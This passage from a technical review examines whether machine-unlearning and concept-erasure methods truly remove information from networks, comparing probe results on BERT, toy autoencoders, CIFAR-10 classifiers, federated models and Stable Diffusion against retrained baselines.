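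The low scores for removal don't prove that the subject's number was still recoverable. Canby and colleagues trained the scoring probes on unedited vectors, and such probes can give wrong answers with high confidence on erased vectors. They acknowledge this mismatch and point out that every subject in an English sentence has a number, so a vector with its number erased doesn't correspond to any real input.

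They also found that linear replacement was the most reliable method in layers 10 to 12, while edits based on a non-linear probe were more reliable in layers 1 to 9. They suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers. If so, a null result from linear erasure would be least informative in those layers.

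## Features and classes that networks suppress without deleting

The erasers described so far edit a network's representations from outside. Developers can also train the network to stop outputting certain information. Researchers call this machine unlearning when the aim is a network that behaves as if it had never seen certain training data. They usually judge unlearning by the network's outputs, for example by whether a classifier still predicts the class it was trained to unlearn. But the last layer alone can produce the right outputs while earlier layers still encode the class, so researchers have started to check with probes.

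### A feature the network no longer needs

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained networks small enough to trace every feature. Each input is a list of 16 numbers, one per feature. A feature is 0, meaning absent, 90% of the time, and otherwise lies between 0.2 and 1. The network compresses the list x into four activations h and then tries to reproduce it:

h = Ex, x̂ = r(Uh + b), where r is the ReLU

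The hidden layer is the sum e₁x₁ + … + e₁₆x₁₆, where eᵢ is column i of E. The network therefore stores every feature linearly in Garg and colleagues' sense. Sixteen vectors can't all be perpendicular in four dimensions, so the features have to overlap. In the main experiments, Samanta and colleagues gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite vectors.

They then trained the network to stop reporting B by adding the square of its output to the loss:

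average of [(1/16)·Σᵢ(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² + x̂_B²]

The sum still includes a penalty for failing to reproduce B, so when B has the value t, the best output is y = t/17, which minimises (y − t)²/16 + y². Dividing every output by 17 keeps the inputs ranked in the same order, so minimising this loss doesn't require the network to lose information about B. When a smooth output function replaced r, the typical size of B's output shrank from 0.136 to 0.007, but its AUC for detecting B stayed at 0.85. With r, training pushed most of B's outputs to exactly zero, and the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50.

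E stayed frozen in these tests, so the hidden layer couldn't lose B. Restoring a single offset, b_B, to its old value brought the AUC back to 0.82. Applying LEACE to the hidden layer also reduced the AUC to 0.50, but it raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.044. No linear map can delete one of two opposite vectors and keep the other. If the vectors have a cosine ρ strictly between −1 and 1, such a map exists, but it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²).

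In the next tests, E could change as well. Samanta and colleagues probed the hidden layer with logistic regression and with gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small sets of threshold rules. The table gives the length of B's vector and the probes' AUCs, averaged over 30 networks.

| Further training | Length of e_B | Linear probe | Trees | Trees, noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E frozen | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
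| All outputs, with the penalty on B | 0.0023 | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |
| The other 15 outputs only | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| The other 15 outputs only, B always absent | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| B's output only, with the penalty | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

The penalty on B was unnecessary. Training only the other 15 outputs shrank B's vector to about an eightieth of its original length. B was independent of the other features, so it didn't help reconstruct them and only interfered with their outputs. When B never appeared in the inputs, it caused no interference and its vector kept its length.

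Samanta and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which the rest of the network stays fixed and its outputs respond linearly to B. The loss on the other outputs is then

loss(v) = loss(0) + (σ²/n)·vᵀHv

where v is B's vector, σ² is B's variance, n is the number of outputs, and H measures how strongly v affects the other outputs. The slope of this loss is proportional to v, so gradient descent slows down as v shrinks. Any part of v that affects the other outputs decays exponentially and never quite reaches zero. In the actual experiments, the four leftover weights were about 0.001 each, roughly the size of one step of the training procedure, so they may be no more than jitter.

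### Surviving noise and surviving a linear probe

Linear probes on these networks were close to chance, but trees could still detect B with an AUC of 0.72. The design of the inputs suggests how. On 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, of inputs, none of the other 15 features is present. The hidden layer is then exactly zero if B is absent and very slightly off zero if B is present, and trees can put a threshold on each side of zero. Suppose they detect B perfectly on these inputs and guess on the other 79.4%. They then have to guess how to rank a positive and a negative example only when both come from that 79.4%, so the AUC would be

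1 − 0.794²/2 ≈ 0.68

This is most of the way to the measured 0.72. If the explanation is right, B is still a direction in the hidden layer, and the linear probe fails because the other features vary far more along that direction, not because training has made the encoding non-linear.

Samanta and colleagues also added random noise to the hidden layer's activations, at 10% of their typical size before suppression. The trees' AUC fell to about 0.50, compared with 0.92 for networks whose hidden layer hadn't changed. So B's signal had become too small for the trees to detect through the noise.

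A linear probe mainly tests the shape of a code, while noise tests its size. The difference is easy to see with the direction and XOR codes from the first section. Suppose the units take the values ±1 or ±0.001, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best possible AUCs are:

| Code | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Non-linear probe, noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, ±1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
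| Direction, ±0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| XOR, ±1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR, ±0.001 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Other features can make a direction harder for a linear probe to detect without weakening the direction itself. When Samanta and colleagues trained the other outputs with B always absent, the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.70. B's vector was unchanged, and the trees detected B about as well as before, with or without noise. The vectors of the other features had moved, which changed the background against which the linear probe had to find B.

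Information that disappears under noise can still leak, because someone who receives the exact activations can exploit a tiny signal. But the 0.72 may not carry over to real networks, where activations are rarely exactly zero. Samanta and colleagues describe the tree probe as exploratory and the noise as a stress test, not a model of naturally occurring noise. The change was milder in another 30 networks, which had learned their own feature vectors. There, the trees' AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.78 without noise and from 0.75 to 0.59 with it. Near-chance linear probes may not be typical either. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained much larger models against internal readings of a concept, and fresh linear probes still recovered the concept in most settings.

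### Image classifiers that forget a class

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on image classifiers. In the main experiment, the researchers used each method to try to make a classifier forget airplanes, one of the ten classes it had learned from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For comparison, they trained new networks without airplane images. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer to predict all ten original classes. The table gives accuracies in percent.

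| Network | Output, airplanes | Probe, airplanes | Probe, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0 | 45.1 | 98.3 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 46.0 | 98.1 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6 | 49.4 | 85.2 |
| UNSIR | 0 | 54.2 | 23.9 |
| SSD | 0 | 70.2 | 97.4 |
| POUR-D | 0.02 | 70.2 | 96.5 |
| Amnesiac | 0 | 74.7 | 97.5 |
| POUR-P | 0 | 83.4 | 98.1 |

Four methods reduced the output accuracy on airplanes to 0% or close to it, yet the probe still recognised 70% to 83% of them. Hidden memory does not explain all of the difference between these figures and the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The probe also recognised 45% of airplanes in the retrained network, which had never seen an airplane with its label. A network that can tell birds, ships and trucks apart probably has features for wings, sky and metal surfaces, and a probe can combine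 these into a rough airplane detector.

The evidence for memory is therefore the excess over 45.1%, which is 25 to 38 points for these four methods. One can also express it as a share of the difference that training on airplanes made:

(probe − retrained) / (original − retrained)

This share is only 2% for SCRUB, 47% for SSD and POUR-D, 56% for Amnesiac and 72% for POUR-P. UNSIR's 54.2% is hard to interpret because the method also badly damaged the network's representation of the other classes.

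The excess is large, but its size is uncertain. Yong and colleagues give a single probe score for retraining, so we don't know how much the score varies between retrained networks. They also don't mention testing the probe on held-out images. The unlearned networks had once trained on these same airplane photographs, so the probe may partly rely on traces of individual images. Such traces would still come from the forgotten data, but they wouldn't help recognise new airplanes. Yong and colleagues also trained the probe for only ten epochs, or passes through the data. A longer-trained or non-linear probe might have found more in the retrained network.

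The probe results also conflict with another measure in the study, centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA computes how similar one network's representations of each pair of images are, does the same for a second network, and compares the two sets of similarities. A score of 1 means that the two networks' representations match up to rotation and rescaling. On airplanes, ten retrained networks mostly scored between 0.78 and 0.84 with one another. SCRUB scored only 0.52 with them, although its linear probe result was almost identical to theirs. POUR-P had one of the highest CKA scores of the seven methods, 0.63, but also the most readable airplanes. A low CKA score shows that a network differs from retrained ones, but not that it retains information about the class. UNSIR, for example, scored 0.02, presumably because it damaged the whole representation.

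Relearning speed should also be compared with that of retrained networks. Yong and colleagues trained the networks further on five airplane images and counted the epochs until they recognised 90% of new airplanes. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached 90%, after 44 to 48 epochs, so relearning alone isn't evidence that a network had kept the class. SSD needed 25 to 35 epochs and two of three POUR-D runs needed 15 or 16, with better accuracy on the other classes than the retrained networks had. SCRUB needed only 4 or 5, but its accuracy on the other classes was then 0%, as expected if it labelled every image an airplane. Amnesiac never reached 90%, even though a linear probe could recognise most airplanes. Relearning doesn't always require examples of what was lost. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that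 further training of small networks could rebuild an erased concept. For two of three erasure methods, this sometimes happened even when the training data was unrelated to the concept.

### How well retrained networks separate an unseen class

In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning in vertical federated learning, where several organisations hold different parts of each example and each sends a representation of its part to the organisation that has the labels. Because other parties see these directly, suppressing information in the model's output doesn't protect the representations.

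Their probe predicts whether an example belongs to the forgotten class. Always predicting "no" would be 90% accurate on the full CIFAR-10, so their scores in the 80s imply that they used equal numbers of examples from inside and outside the class, which puts chance at about 50%. They define the *forgetting gap* as the linear probe's accuracy on the unlearned network minus its accuracy on a retrained one.

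The table compares retraining with Boundary Unlearning, which shifts a classifier's decision boundaries. On most of these datasets, Boundary Unlearning brought output accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% or close to it. All scores are percentages averaged over three runs. The last column takes the better of the two probe scores for each network and gives the difference between them in percentage points.

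| Dataset | Retrained, linear | Retrained, non-linear | Unlearned, linear | Unlearned, non-linear | Gap between best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 87.1 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3 | 71.6 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 5.1 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 78.0 | 80.8 | 94.6 | 92.6 | 13.8 |
| Brain tumour scans | 79.6 | 80.4 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 8.5 |
| ModelNet (3D objects) | 71.6 | 65.1 | 79.2 | 76.0 | 7.6 |
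| Yahoo Answers (text) | 53.6 | 54.8 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 6.2 |

On CIFAR-10, probes identified the missing class in retrained networks with 83.3% or 86.7% accuracy. The forgetting gap was 4.8 points with the linear probe but only 0.4 with the non-linear one. The class was almost as recognisable after retraining as after unlearning, but in a form that linear probes detect less well. A gap measured with linear probes can therefore come from how the information is encoded rather than how much of it there is. On the COVID-19 X-rays, the gap is large with both probes, which is much better evidence of leftover information.

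The baseline, a linear probe's score on a network retrained without one class, ranged from 71.4% to 87.4% across the ten CIFAR-10 classes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was 99.4%. That left an unlearned network almost no room to score higher, so the test couldn't have detected any memory of the missing class.

Extending Boundary Unlearning to 20 epochs reduced the forgetting gap on CIFAR-10 to 0.6 points, but accuracy on the remaining classes fell to 21.8%, compared with 89.7% after retraining. On the X-rays, the gap was still 15.9 points.

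Yu and colleagues also tried to detect the removal of random examples instead of a whole class. Linear probes scored about 50% with every method, including simple fine-tuning on the remaining data. This shows little about whether the methods worked, because linear probes may be unable to tell which individual examples a network has seen.

### What a claim of hidden memory needs

The probe scores of 70% to 83% that Yong and colleagues report for unlearned networks are not comparable with the 83% to 87% that Yu and colleagues report for retrained ones, so the lower scores don't show that the unlearned networks remember nothing. Yong and colleagues measured the share of airplanes that a ten-way probe labels correctly. Airplanes make up a tenth of its training data, so the probe will tend to give a doubtful image one of the other nine labels. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy on a balanced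 yes/no question, where guessing would be right half the time. Yong and colleagues also started their networks from weights trained on CIFAR-100, while Yu and colleagues divided each input between two parties. The only fair baseline for the 70% to 83% is the 45.1% from the same study.

To show that a network retains hidden memory of a class, researchers therefore need to compare it with networks retrained without the forgotten data. The retrained networks should have the same architecture and starting weights, and researchers should probe them for the same class in the same way. They need several retrained networks to measure how much the score varies by chance. As in other erasure tests, researchers should try several different attackers, but here they should also run each one on the retrained networks. The random-network controls described earlier are too weak for this purpose, because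 an untrained network lacks the general features that a network learns from the remaining classes.

If the aim is to stop anyone from recognising the class in the representations, the right baseline is chance, as it was for gender in the biographies, rather than retraining. Yes/no accuracies remain well above 50% on most datasets even after retraining, so an unlearning method can do as well as retraining and still leave the class easy to recognise.

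### Concepts removed from image generators

Developers also try to remove concepts from diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between avoiding a concept and destroying it. A model avoids a concept if the usual prompts no longer produce it but the model could still draw it. If the concept is destroyed, the model is unlikely to draw it whatever the input.

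One study used seven methods to remove ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With ordinary prompts, a classifier found the removed concept in at most 4.4% of the images. The study then used stronger tests, which searched for other inputs, supplied part of an image or disturbed the generation process. In one of these tests, the rate rose from 4.4% to 71.2% for UCE, a method that edits how the text guides the image. For gradient ascent, which trains the generator to make the concept less likely, the rate stayed at 0.6%. But gradient ascent did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52.2% of its images, compared with 75.0% for UCE.

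The tests didn't always agree. A method called STEREO seemed to have nearly destroyed the concept when the researchers searched for inputs that would bring it back, with rates of at most 6.3%. But the rate was 21.2% when the STEREO generator finished an image that the original generator had begun, compared with 3.2% for gradient ascent. In another test, the generators filled in the missing part of a picture, and the classifier found the concept 62% to 69% of the time after every method. This is weak evidence, because the classifier also saw the part of the picture that the researchers had supplied.

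Lu and colleagues compared the edited generators with the original, but not with one trained without the concept. Such a generator might also produce the concept occasionally, because some of the tests supply information about it. The low rates for gradient ascent suggest that this information isn't enough to explain UCE's 71.2%. But gradient ascent weakened the generator in general, so it is an imperfect substitute for training without the concept.
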